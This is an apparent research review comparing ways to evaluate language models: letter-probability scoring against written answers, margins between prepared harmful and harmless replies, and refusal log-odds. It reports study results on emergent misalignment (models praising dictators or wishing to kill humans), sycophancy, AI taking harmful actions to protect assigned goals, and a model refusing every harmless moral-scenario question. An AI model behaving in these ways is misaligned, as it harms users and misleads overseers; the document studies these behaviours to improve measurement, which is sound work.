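Some recent models strongly favor one opening token, and this preference has little to do with the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B gives a single opening token a probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems. When the researchers forced it to start with another of its top 20 tokens, it solved about as many problems. The version without instruction tuning had a much flatter distribution, and its success rate fell from 70% with the most probable opening token to 55% with the twentieth. In that comparison, the first token was less predictive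 of the answer's quality after instruction tuning than before.

### The 2024 comparison

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often letter scoring and written answers disagree. They tested six instruction-tuned models, all now several generations old: Llama-2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the larger Mixtral. The main test used 414 questions on public issues from Pew Research Center surveys, such as whether the respondent has a favourable opinion of the United Nations. The answer options included "Refused".

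The researchers asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. They also tried four instructions. The loosest was to select one option, a stricter one was to reply with only a single letter, and the strictest was to start the answer with a single letter. The fourth included a made-up example that ended with "Answer: C".

For every prompt, the researchers recorded the most probable letter and had the model write a reply with greedy decoding. A classifier then labelled each reply with the option it gave, or as a refusal. They had trained the classifier on replies labelled by hand, and it was right on 99% of its test set. The mismatch rate is the share of cases in which the letter and the reply gave different answers.

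For Llama-2-Chat, the mismatch rate fell from 66.2% in the 7-billion-parameter model to 13.3% in the 70-billion-parameter model. The Mistral models generally had lower mismatch rates than the Llama models. Moving from the loosest to the strictest instruction reduced the mismatch in five of the six models, but replies still differed from the most probable letters even under an explicit instruction to start with a letter.

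In five of the six models, the made-up example produced more mismatches than the strictest instruction did. With "Answer: C" in the prompt, letter scoring gave C about 85% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 32% under the strictest instruction. The written answers to the same prompts were spread much more evenly. Someone running a test could easily mistake this effect of one letter in the instructions for the model's opinion.

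Refusals caused a good part of the mismatch. The 7-billion-parameter Llama model refused as many as 51.4% of the opinion questions, while the 70-billion-parameter model refused fewer than 10%. Letter scoring registers a refusal only if the letter next to "Refused" is the most probable, which it may not be when the model declines in its own words. But Wang and colleagues also found many mismatches unrelated to safety. Both the mismatch and refusal rates fell when they sampled replies at higher temperatures, so the amount of mismatch depends partly on how the answers are generated.

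They then repeated the comparison on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge, using the instruction that tells the model to give only a single letter.

| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy of letter scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
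| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

The accuracy scores differ far less than the individual answers. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, more than half of the answers changed but accuracy moved by only 6 points, because some answers went from right to wrong, others from wrong to right, and many from one wrong option to another. An evaluator who compares only the two averages can wrongly conclude that the methods agree. That mistake matters if the evaluator wants to know which questions a model gets wrong, but not if they only need the average.

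### Refusals that letter scoring turns into answers

In the MMLU subject "moral scenarios", the changes all go in one direction. Each question describes two short scenarios and asks in which the narrator does something clearly wrong. In one example, the narrator brakes to avoid a ball in the road in one scenario and teaches some children to play the xylophone in the other. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat refused to answer any of the 895 questions.

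A user would have seen only refusals in this subject, so the model's score on written answers was zero. Letter scoring still recorded an answer to all 895 questions. Because each question has four options, even random letters would have earned about 224 correct answers. The letter score therefore makes it look as if the model answers questions about morality with some success.

Which number to use depends on the purpose of the test. If the questions were about dangerous chemistry, an evaluator might want to know what the model has learned even if it refuses to share it, since later training could remove the refusals. The letter score is an attempt to measure that knowledge. An evaluator who wants to know what users will receive needs the written replies.

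### Stability under small changes to the question

A score is of little use if it depends on the order of the options, and earlier work had shown that letter scoring often favours particular letters. *Look at the Text* tests whether written answers have the same problem. It uses four models and MMLU questions, and changes the prompts by adding typing errors, swapping words or reordering the options. It measures consistency as the entropy of the answers, which is 0 when the model always gives the same answer and 1 when its answers are split evenly between two.

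When the options were reordered, the entropy of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers was 1.04 with letter scoring and 0.68 with written answers. For Gemma-7B, it was 0.87 and 0.56. For Mistral-7B, whose letter and written answers disagreed on only 10% of questions, it was 0.52 with both methods. Adding three options to each question, including "I don't know", changed the Llama and Gemma models' letter answers on up to nearly 70% of questions and their written answers on far fewer.

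Some of the stability of written answers comes from refusals. A model that refuses every version of a question counts as perfectly consistent, which is how Llama-2-7B-Chat got a perfect score for lack of letter bias on the moral scenarios. Refusals can't explain the result for Gemma-7B, which rarely gave answers outside the listed options and was still much more consistent in its written answers than in its most probable letters.

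Gemma-7B also had the largest gap in accuracy, with 30.2% for letter scoring and 50.8% for written answers. Random guessing would score 25%. The model usually began its reply by repeating "Answer:", so the letter came a few tokens after the position where the scorer read the probabilities. Reading them at the later position improved consistency slightly, but written answers still did better. The same was true for the Llama models, whose replies always began with a space.

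### The same models with another prompt

Lyu and colleagues found that letter scoring usually matched written answers more often after instruction tuning, whereas the results above suggest that tuning makes letter scoring worse. They tested five pairs of models, with and without instruction tuning, on three multiple-choice tests. The tuned model had the higher agreement in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, agreement for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model was 26.4% before tuning and 82.9% after.

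The two studies share several models and one test, MMLU, which makes their agreement rates directly comparable. The middle column of this table is 100% minus the mismatch rate.

| Model | Agreement in Wang and colleagues | Agreement in Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 48.6% | 81.4% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 64.7% | 76.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 86.8% | 84.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.9% and 89.8% (two versions) | 39.2% |

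The prompts probably explain much of this. For letter scoring, Lyu and colleagues ended the prompt with "The correct answer is", which makes a model unlikely to begin with "Sure" or a refusal. That would help the small Llama models, which had the most trouble starting with a letter, but it doesn't explain why agreement for Mistral was so much lower. Given the reversal, evaluators can't assume that a model's high agreement rate in a published study will hold with a different prompt.

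A fairly high agreement rate can also hide a large bias. On TruthfulQA, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat model gave the same answer under both methods 78.1% of the time, yet its accuracy was 55.6% with written answers and 35.8% with letter scoring. The methods disagreed on 21.9% of the questions and their accuracy differed by 19.8 points, so in nearly all the disagreements the written answer must have been right and the letter wrong. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama model in the earlier table, disagreements on half of the questions changed accuracy by only 6 points. TruthfulQA is closer to a safety test than MMLU is, and an evaluator who used letter scoring there would have thought the model much less truthful than its replies were.

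### Has the gap narrowed in newer models?

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect because the newer studies examine related questions rather than repeating the 2024 comparison on current models. One obstacle is limited access to token probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, could only partly apply letter scoring to GPT-4o, whose interface returned just the 20 most probable tokens, and could not apply it to Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 or two reasoning models.

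The most encouraging result comes from *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested three Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions. On 240 passages, the most probable letter matched the model's greedy answer every time the software could identify an answer in the model's output. The gap can therefore be close to zero when recent models of modest size answer plain questions on harmless topics. However, these questions gave the models no reason to refuse, and refusals were a major cause of the mismatch in 2024.

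The method can still fail badly in these models, as the same paper's main experiment shows. The models were given a reading question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D, and had to estimate how many out of 100 readers would answer it correctly. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and scoring used the probabilities of those five numbers at the first position. But the models started by answering the quoted question. For the smallest Qwen3 model, a letter was the most probable token in 118 of 120 prompts, and the five numbers together had a median probability of about 10⁻¹⁵.

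Dividing each of five probabilities by their total produces a normal-looking forecast even when all five are tiny. The forecasts from the three Qwen3 models averaged 0.49 at telling correct readers from incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Guo and colleagues deleted the quoted instruction, the models no longer began their responses with a letter.

This matters for judges as well as for the models under test. A judge prompt quotes someone else's request, which may contain instructions, and some evaluation software reads the verdict from the first token of the judge's reply. Guo and colleagues found that 27 of the 131 judge configurations in OpenCompass, a widely available evaluation package, quote a lettered question and then take the first A or B from the judge's reply.

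They suggest two remedies. The first is to add up the probabilities of all the permitted answers before dividing by the total. A sum below one half means that the model would usually write something else. In the invented example at the start of this section the sum is 0.07, which would have revealed the problem. The second is to write the beginning of the reply for the model, which is called prefilling. Prefilling "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the median sum above one half in all nine models they tested, and raised the average score of the Qwen3 forecasts from 0.49 to 0.62.

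Neither remedy is completely reliable. In another of their tests, the words "True" and "False" had a tiny combined probability, but the ratio between them still distinguished right from wrong answers better than chance. A low sum is therefore a reason for caution, but the score may still be useful. Even with a prefilled opening, Mistral-7B-Instruct had a probability below 0.0001 of giving a valid number in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers. Among the other instruction-tuned models with 30 numbers to choose from, that probability ranged from 0.002 to nearly 1.

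Prefilling raises another problem in safety tests. A reply that already begins with "The correct answer is" can't begin with "I'm sorry", so the technique makes letters and text agree partly by making refusals harder. The result shows which option the model favours once it has started to answer, but not how likely a user would be to get an answer at all.

### Question format is a separate choice

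An evaluator who replaces letter scoring with judged answers to open-ended questions changes both the scoring method and the question format.

| | Scored from probabilities | Scored from written replies |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice question | Most probable letter | Letter found in the reply |
| Open-ended question | Refusal tokens or a prepared text | Judge's label |

The comparisons of letters and written answers above all kept the multiple-choice format and changed the scoring. Two studies often cited alongside them scored written replies throughout and changed the format of the question, so their results are not evidence against reading probabilities.

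*Fake Alignment* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2023) is the earlier of the two. Its best-known numbers are average safety scores of 94.94% on open-ended tests and 78.3% on multiple-choice tests. These averages cover different existing test sets, so the difference could come from the questions as much as from the format.

The paper's own experiment is better. The researchers wrote safety questions in five categories and gave each one to 14 models as both an open question and a multiple-choice question. The multiple-choice version offered safe and unsafe responses, and a pattern-matching program extracted the chosen letter from the model's reply. GPT-3.5-Turbo was 100% safe on the open questions and 96% safe on the multiple-choice version. Baichuan2-7B scored 97% and 20%, and MOSS-SFT scored 95% and 11%. The averages across all 14 models were about 95% and 51%.

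*Fake Alignment* attributes this to safety training that teaches a style of answering without any deeper grasp of what is safe. As a control, the researchers asked the models 100 science questions in both formats. Scores differed by only 5 points on average, so the models could evidently handle multiple choice. The researchers also trained two of the models further on safe answers to the open questions. Both then scored 100% on the open questions, but on multiple choice one gained only 12 points and the other lost 4.

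The scoring rule exaggerates the gap, though the explanation may be partly right. A model passed a multiple-choice safety question only if it chose the safe option in every order of the options. With two options and two orders, a model that guesses would pass a quarter of the time, and one that always picks A would never pass. Scores of 11% and 20% are below the guessing rate, which suggests a fixed preference for certain letters rather than for unsafe answers. The paper describes this rule for the safety questions but not for the science questions used as a control, which may have been scored less strictly. A model that refused to choose would presumably fail too, since its reply contains no letter to extract.

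Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, repeats the comparison with much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. In the format experiment, five models answered 220 items in matching multiple-choice and open-ended versions. They answered each version both through a direct call and through a procedure that combines several answers. The two setups gave almost the same overall results, so the scores below pool them.

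| Test | Items | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinion) | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% |

On all three safety tests, the models looked safer with open questions. BBQ asks about people from different social groups, and for some questions the correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. The 4.8-point difference on BBQ is only 29 answers out of 600, but it was in the same direction for every model. Vague replies to the unanswerable questions don't explain most of the difference, because it was larger, at 8.2 points, on the questions that can be answered from the passage.

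The sycophancy result matters more for anyone choosing between models, because whether GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.6 comes first depends on the format. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% with multiple choice and 60.0% with open questions, while Opus 4.6 scored 42.1% and 75.0%. Gringras suggests that the multiple-choice version shows the model the flattering answer, whereas in the open version the model would have to come up with it.

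Neither the multiple-choice nor the open-ended answers were scored by letter probability, so that method can't have caused the gap. But the grading changed along with the format, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a judge model labelled the open-ended ones. A lenient judge model would produce the same pattern on the safety tests. A second language model checked 30 of the open-ended BBQ replies and found no lenient labels, which is mildly reassuring. Gringras considers scoring by humans who don't know the original labels the stronger check.

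Format also affects scores on knowledge tests, often in the opposite direction, as with MMLU in the table. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) finds that models can often answer popular multiple-choice questions from the options alone. When models wrote their own answers without seeing the options, and these were compared with a reference answer, the ranking of several models changed.

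Changing the format and changing the scoring can shift results in opposite directions, so a study that changes both at once could find no difference even when both matter. On MMLU, for example, switching the scoring from letters to written answers raised the 7-billion Llama model's accuracy by 6 points, while switching the format from multiple choice to open questions lowered the 2026 models' average by 9 points. These figures come from different models, so they can't be combined.

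Some safety researchers have already stopped giving models answer options. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) measures deception, power seeking and similar behaviour with an open-ended extension of a set of 4,174 multiple-choice questions. This brings the test closer to ordinary use but requires a judge to assess the answers.

### When letter scoring is still a reasonable choice

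Letter scoring takes little compute and has no sampling noise, while scoring written answers introduces other measurement errors. When Wang and colleagues searched replies for a pattern such as "C.", they identified the chosen option correctly only 55% of the time. An off-the-shelf language model given the same task was correct 35% of the time without examples and 72% with four, while a classifier trained on 80 hand-labelled replies reached 96%. Replacing letter scoring with a crude text search may therefore make the measurement worse. Judging open replies has a similar weakness. Gringras reports that a keyword-based refusal detector would have changed four of five exploratory findings, and reversed some of them.

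Agreement was also higher in larger models, at least within the Llama-2 family. On the opinion questions, the 70-billion model had a mismatch rate of 13.3%, a fifth of the 7-billion model's. Of the models Lyu and colleagues tested, the 70-billion chat model had the highest agreement on two of the three tests, with 84.5% on MMLU and 93.4% on Belebele, a reading test. Today's leading models are far more capable than any of these, so they are unlikely to have more trouble starting a reply with a letter on request. The 2024 results don't show whether today's models would refuse a sensitive question instead, which depends on training rather than size.

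Letter scoring is a decent choice for large multiple-choice tests of knowledge, or for tracking one model during training, if the topics are unlikely to provoke refusals. The evaluator should record the total probability of the permitted letters, vary their order, and have the model write answers to a few hundred of the questions to measure how often they differ from the most probable letters. If the model may refuse to discuss the topics, the evaluator needs written replies to all the questions, because the letters alone can't show which questions the model would have declined.

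## Does the likelihood of a harmful text show how often the model would write it?

Most harmful requests don't come with lettered answer choices. To test a model on these requests without sampling, an evaluator can use fixed-response scoring, which means preparing whole replies and computing the probability the model gives to each.

The simplest version uses one harmful text. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compares three versions of a 32-billion-parameter coding model this way: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and a version that further training on insecure code had made broadly harmful. In the prepared text, a user asks an assistant for a wish, and the assistant replies that it would like to kill humans who are dangerous to it. The instruction-tuned model gave this reply a much lower probability than the other two, which gave it similar probabilities. Giordani concludes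 that training on insecure code wore away earlier safety training instead of teaching the model something new.

The probability of a single text is hard to interpret because it also depends on the text's length, vocabulary and style. A model that has switched to shorter sentences would give a lower probability to any long-winded reply, harmful or not. Researchers therefore usually compare the probabilities of two texts.

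### The margin between two prepared replies

For each prompt x, the evaluator prepares a harmful reply and a harmless one, and subtracts their log-probabilities:

margin(x) = log P(harmful reply | x) − log P(harmless reply | x)

A positive margin means the harmful reply is more probable than the other reply. With natural logarithms, a margin of 3 means it is about 20 times as probable, since e³ ≈ 20.

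Researchers account for reply length in two ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) divides each log-probability by the number of tokens in the reply. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses summed log-probabilities but pairs replies of similar length. *Prefix Probing* (2025) takes per-token averages over a set of short refusal openings and a set of short agreement openings, and uses these averages to flag harmful prompts.

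Per-token and summed margins are on very different scales. If both replies have 300 tokens, a per-token margin of only −0.01 means a difference of −3 between the summed log-probabilities, which makes the harmless reply about 20 times as probable. Per-token averages also depend on how a model splits text into tokens, so they aren't strictly comparable between model families.

### Why a preference is not a frequency

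A margin compares one harmful reply with one harmless reply, while the per-prompt harm probability covers many harmful replies. In this invented example, two models have the same margin for every possible pair of replies, but one is a hundred times as likely as the other to write something harmful.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of possible harmful replies | 1,000 | 10 |
| Number of possible harmless replies | 1,500 | 2,490 |
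| Probability of each reply | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Margin for any pair | 0 | 0 |
| Per-prompt harm probability | 40% | 0.4% |

The reason becomes clearer if the log-probability of a harmful reply is split into two parts:

log P(reply) = log P(any harmful reply) + log P(this reply, given that the reply is harmful)

A safety test is meant to measure the first part, and the second depends on the wording. The log-probability of a harmless reply splits in the same way. If one model gives harmful replies 40% of the time and another 0.4% of the time, the first part changes the margin by only about 5, from −0.4 to −5.5. The wording part can easily reach −50 for a reply of 100 tokens, and it may differ by tens between two replies that a judge would treat alike. Unless the wording parts happen to cancel, they dominate the margin.

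The probability of the prepared harmful reply does give a guaranteed minimum for the harm probability, provided that the judge would label the reply harmful. The minimum is rarely useful. A reply with a log-probability of −40 shows only that the model writes something harmful at least four times in 10¹⁸ draws. (The exact value matters more when the harm consists of one specific text, such as a leaked password.)

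A test that allows only two options also leaves out replies that choose neither. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) therefore distinguishes how often replies commit to an option from which option those replies favour. If 10% of a model's free replies commit to an option and 30% of those choose the harmful one, the harm probability is 3%, but a test that allows only the two options would give 30%.

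### Both methods on the same sentences

Few studies run probability scoring and sampling on the same material. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) did so in *Agree to Disagree?* for misgendering, which means using the wrong pronouns or other gendered words for someone. Misgendering is a narrower harm than most safety tests cover, but the comparison is clean because the prepared texts are almost identical apart from the pronoun.

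In the probability test, the model receives a short text that makes a person's pronouns clear and later has a blank for a pronoun. The software fills the blank with each of four pronouns ("he", "she", "they" and the newer gender-neutral "xe") and picks the version with the highest average log-probability per token. The model fails the item if that version has the wrong pronoun.

In the generation test, the model continues a text for 50 tokens, and a program checks whether the first pronoun is correct. A continuation without a pronoun also counts as correct.

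The researchers used three existing datasets. Two of them, MISGENDERED and RUFF, consisted of sentences with blanks, so the researchers cut each text off before the blank and sampled five continuations. Filling in the correct pronoun first and sampling from the end of the text gave similar results. The third dataset, TANGO, already used written continuations. For this dataset, they shortened the model's own continuation until it had only one pronoun, then rewrote it with each of the four pronouns.

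The six models tested came from the Llama-3.1, OLMo-2 and Mixtral families. None of their names has the usual label for an instruction-tuned version, so they were probably base models, and the exact figures may not apply to chat models.

The two methods gave different verdicts on 20.2% of items overall and on 24.2% of items about people who use "xe". On MISGENDERED, the correlation between the verdicts ranged from about −0.05 to 0.18 across models and pronouns, where 0 means no association and 1 means perfect agreement. It was also low on RUFF, but on TANGO it ranged from 0.40 to 0.76.

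Two methods can agree on 80% of items and still be almost uncorrelated if most verdicts are "correct". For example, two methods that each pass 90% of the items independently would agree on about 82% of them. The agreement on MISGENDERED is therefore weak evidence that the probability test can identify the items on which a model will misgender someone.

Subramonian and colleagues suggest that the models would be unlikely to write the sentences in MISGENDERED and RUFF, whereas TANGO's come from the models themselves. That is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison also favours TANGO. Its prepared text comes from the same continuation that is used for the generation verdict, so the same random draw affects both verdicts. On the other datasets, the researchers compare the probability verdict with a single random continuation. Because two random continuations can also disagree with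 each other, the 20.2% is not an error rate for the probability test. For example, if each continuation has a 10% chance of a wrong pronoun, their verdicts differ 18% of the time.

### Why the two methods diverge

The paper also explains the disagreement mathematically. When the model writes, its choice of pronoun depends only on the text before it. The probability test judges the whole sentence, so it picks the pronoun p with the largest value of

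P(p | text before) × P(text after | text before, p)

Suppose a person uses the pronoun "they", and the model gives "they" a probability of 0.6 at the blank and "she" a probability of 0.4. The rest of the prepared sentence has a probability of 0.001 after "they" and 0.002 after "she". Multiplying these gives 0.0006 for the "they" version and 0.0008 for the "she" version. The "she" version scores higher, so the test records misgendering, even though the model would write "they" 60% of the time.

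If the rest of the sentence fitted both pronouns equally well, the test would pick "they" and record a pass. Sampled continuations would still have the wrong pronoun 40% of the time. In general, when the next word is a pronoun, the chance that a sampled pronoun differs from the one the test picks is

1 − P(picked pronoun | text before) / Σ P(pronoun | text before)

where the sum covers all the pronouns that could fill the blank. This is smallest when the test picks the pronoun that the preceding text makes most probable, and it reaches zero only if that pronoun takes all the probability.

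Scoring prepared harmful replies has the same two problems. A reply's score depends partly on its later sentences, which the model might never have reached by itself. And even a clear preference doesn't show how often randomly sampled answers would go against it.

### What people found in the generated text

Two of the paper's authors also read 2,400 continuations, and their labels matched on 96% of a shared sample of 200. The checking program did worse, because it missed wrong pronouns that came after a correct one and counted pronouns that referred to someone else. Models often repeated a name or job title instead of using a pronoun, and the program marked these continuations as correct. Some continuations used no wrong pronoun but added other gendered words, such as calling Elizabeth a girl just after the text had given Elizabeth's pronouns as "he/him/his".

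Part of the disagreement between the methods therefore comes from errors in judging the written text. But the readers needed text written by the models to find these errors, and to find forms of misgendering that nobody had planned to measure. The probability test can detect only differences its designers put into the prepared sentences. Subramonian and colleagues recommend the method that matches how people will use the model, which for a chatbot means open-ended generation.

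### Near-zero margins in models that often misbehave

The closest evidence on safety comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it misbehave on unrelated topics. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that some models trained on insecure code praised dictators or recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code.

Haseeb and Tahir trained three versions of a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. On nine test prompts, they measured the per-token margin and the share of sampled replies that a judge model labelled misaligned, with 16 replies per prompt. On 50 other prompts, they measured how far the margin had moved from the original model's.

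| Training data | Mean margin, 9 prompts | Sampled replies judged misaligned, same 9 prompts | Change in margin from the original model, 50 other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | −0.009 | 38.9% | +0.448 |
| Financial | 0.013 | 50.7% | +0.470 |
| Sports | −0.022 | 41.7% | +0.412 |

Between two fifths and half of these models' replies were misaligned, but an evaluator who saw only the first column might conclude that the models have no particular tendency to give harmful replies.

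The sampled rates are close to the even chance that a margin of zero could also suggest, but another of their models shows that this is a coincidence. That model, trained on harmless medical advice, had a mean margin of −0.151 on a separate set of ten prompts. Read as log-odds, that margin gives a harm probability of 46%, but none of the 112 replies sampled in a pilot run, which used different prompts again, was misaligned.

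The margins are probably near zero because the medical model wrote both replies in every pair, and the researchers selected suitable ones. Two typical replies from one model tend to have similar log-probabilities per token, whatever they are about. Whether a reply is harmful changes that average very little. If a model gives harmful replies 5% of the time, the log-odds of harm are −2.9, which is only −0.015 per token over 200 tokens. A margin this close to zero is therefore compatible with almost any harm rate.

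Nine prompts is also a very small sample. The margins on individual prompts ranged from −0.38 to 0.62, and one prompt had a margin of at least 0.50 in all three models. Without that prompt, the mean margins would be about −0.09, −0.06 and −0.09. The medical model wrote the replies, which may favour it over the other two.

The changes in the last column of the table are much more informative than the margins themselves. The margin rose on at least 49 of the 50 prompts in every model. It also rose on nine of ten further prompts in every model, by an average of about 0.29. Haseeb and Tahir don't report the original model's margin on the nine test prompts, so readers can't compare the change with the sampled rate on the same prompts.

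Another of their experiments allows a rough comparison between margins and behaviour. They replaced the output of a few attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text) with the original model's output. With three heads replaced, the mean margin on the nine prompts fell by 0.057 in the medical model, 0.120 in the financial model and 0.100 in the sports model. With five heads replaced, the misaligned share of sampled replies fell by 16, 38 and 31 percentage points, respectively. The models rank in the same order on both measures, which is mildly encouraging, though three models and two different sets of heads can't establish a relationship. The results also show that an apparently tiny change in a per-token margin can accompany a very large change in behaviour.

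### The case for margins during training

Nadaf makes the most detailed case for using the margin as a main measurement, in a study of whether emergent misalignment relies on internal features that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model already had before the harmful training. Nadaf gives three reasons for preferring the margin to a judged rate.

The judge's scores are coarser than log-probabilities, which vary continuously. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used about ten values, so the share of replies scored below the cut-off of 30 mostly reflects how often it gave one particular score.

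Earlier work had found that training on insecure code has different effects from training on the same code with an explanation that it is for teaching. The judged rates also did not separate these two kinds of training, but the margin did.

Finally, the margin is differentiable, so a researcher can calculate how a tiny change to each of the model's weights would alter it. This can't be done directly for a rate that comes from random draws and a judge's yes-or-no labels. Nadaf used this property to study the first step of training. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, the first step on insecure code pushed the margin further towards misaligned replies than the first step on the teaching version. The average difference was small, at about 7% of the push the two steps shared. A sampled test could hardly detect such a change after a single step.

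The first and third reasons are sound. The second holds only if the two kinds of training affected this model differently, and the sampled replies suggest they didn't. After 375 steps, the margin had risen by 39.5 with insecure code and 35.0 with the teaching version. But over the runs at two checkpoints, the judge labelled 1.8% to 5.2% of replies misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the teaching version. The margin and the judged rate therefore rank the two in opposite orders. The judged rates are uncertain enough that their order may be due to chance, but they don't support the margin's order either. Nadaf acknowledges this and presents the first-step measurement as a finding about training, without claiming that it predicts judged behaviour.

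### When harmless training moves the margin too

Another experiment in the same paper gives a stronger reason for caution. Nadaf trained one version of the model on a mixture of bad examples from four subjects and another on an equally large and varied mixture of harmless ones. The table's first two columns show how much the average log-probability of the prepared replies rose, and the margin column shows the difference between them.

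| Training data | Rise for misaligned replies | Rise for aligned replies | Rise in margin | Sampled replies judged misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad examples | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.4 | 26.9% |
| Harmless examples | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 | 1.0% |

Harmless training raised the margin 86% as much as harmful training did, yet it produced almost no misaligned replies. It also raised the average log-probability of the misaligned replies by 115, equivalent to multiplying a reply's probability by about 10⁵⁰. Those exact replies were still very unlikely after this increase because they had been so improbable before it.

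Nadaf doesn't know why training raised the probability of the aligned replies too. A plausible explanation is that both kinds of training moved the model's style closer to that of the prepared texts. This would change the wording part of the log-probability, which is usually much larger than the part that depends on the harm rate.

Without the harmless comparison, an evaluator would have taken a rise of 44 as serious damage and a rise of 38 as nearly as serious. Only the difference between the margins, about 6 (95% interval 1.3 to 11.3), can count as an effect of the bad content. For the misaligned replies alone, the difference is 13 (8.5 to 17.5). Both intervals exclude zero, so the margin detects that the bad examples had a different effect, but it greatly understates how different the models' behaviour became.

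### Measuring change from written replies

A test can measure change and still use sampled replies, as EMERGE, a benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, does. It compares eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, in models before and after narrow harmful training. It covers eight open-weight models and 13 training datasets, with 3,202 test items.

The software supports several evaluation modes and works out from the fields in a dataset which of them apply. Besides judging free-form replies, it has a "pivotal-token" mode for datasets that supply the beginning of a reply. The misalignment scores in the paper come from free-form replies, sampled and judged. They could hardly come from margins, given how the paper defines a score. For each behaviour, r is the share of coherent replies that the judge labels misaligned, and the score is

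(r after training − r before training) / (1 − r before training)

If a model was deceptive in 60% of replies before training and 80% afterwards, the score is 0.5, because the rate rose halfway from 60% to 100%. Calculating this score requires the actual rates, which can't be worked out from a margin.

The benchmark also has to separate misaligned replies from refusals and nonsense. A refusal counts as a safe reply for dangerous content but is left out of the deception rate, because it contains no claim to check. The judge rates coherence separately, and the share of coherent replies fell after training in all eight models, by an average of 26.5 percentage points in the worst case. A margin would not show this decline, because the prepared replies are coherent whatever the model would write.

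Domingues and colleagues also trained models on harmless answers to the same prompts for 12 of the 13 datasets, and those models' scores stayed close to zero. In Nadaf's experiment, however, harmless training moved the margin almost as much as harmful training did. The two studies used different models and data, but the difference in their results fits the idea that margins reflect changes in wording that don't affect a judge's verdict.

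Judging a model's replies can still miss a change if the evaluator asks the wrong questions. Models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the field's eight standard free-form questions, but EMERGE found that their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. A set of prepared pairs about discrimination might have detected that shift.

### When a margin is good evidence

A margin is good evidence of change when the evaluator scores the same pairs of replies before and after training, and also scores them with a model trained similarly on harmless data. The evaluator should use many prompts and report the results for harmful and harmless replies separately, because a margin can rise while both become more probable. The prepared replies should come from several models, or at least not from just one of the models being compared. Margins then suit jobs that would otherwise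 need too much sampling, such as checking hundreds of stages of a training run or finding which parts of a network affect a behaviour.

A margin is not evidence of a harm rate, and a developer shouldn't use one to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. It is also weak evidence that one model family is safer than another, since the families may just phrase things differently. If a margin changes in a worrying way, the evaluator can sample replies from the model versions before and after the change and have a judge label them. This takes far less work than sampling at every stage of training, and it shows whether the replies users would see have changed too.

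## Can the first words of a reply show whether the model will refuse?

Harmful replies vary so much in wording that the probability of any one of them means little. Instruction-tuned models, however, tend to begin refusals with the same few phrases, which makes refusals well suited to first-token scoring.

### The refusal log-odds

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give the usual formula. For each family of models, they choose a set R of tokens that often begin refusals. They add up the probabilities of these tokens at the first position of the reply and convert the total to log-odds:

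P(refusal opening) = Σ p(t), summed over the tokens t in R

refusal log-odds = log [ P(refusal opening) / (1 − P(refusal opening)) ]

If the tokens in R have a total probability of 0.70, the other tokens share 0.30, and the log-odds are log(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. A total of 0.99 gives log-odds of 4.6, and 0.999 gives 6.9. Although 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, the second leaves the other tokens a tenth as much probability.

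(Arditi and colleagues call this number the "refusal metric". Their "refusal score" is a search for refusal phrases in the written reply.)

Log-odds above zero mean that the refusal openings are more probable in total than all other openings. Greedy decoding can still choose an opening from the less probable group. If the refusal opening "I" has a probability of 0.40, "Sure" 0.35 and "Here" 0.25, greedy decoding starts with "I", but the log-odds are −0.41.

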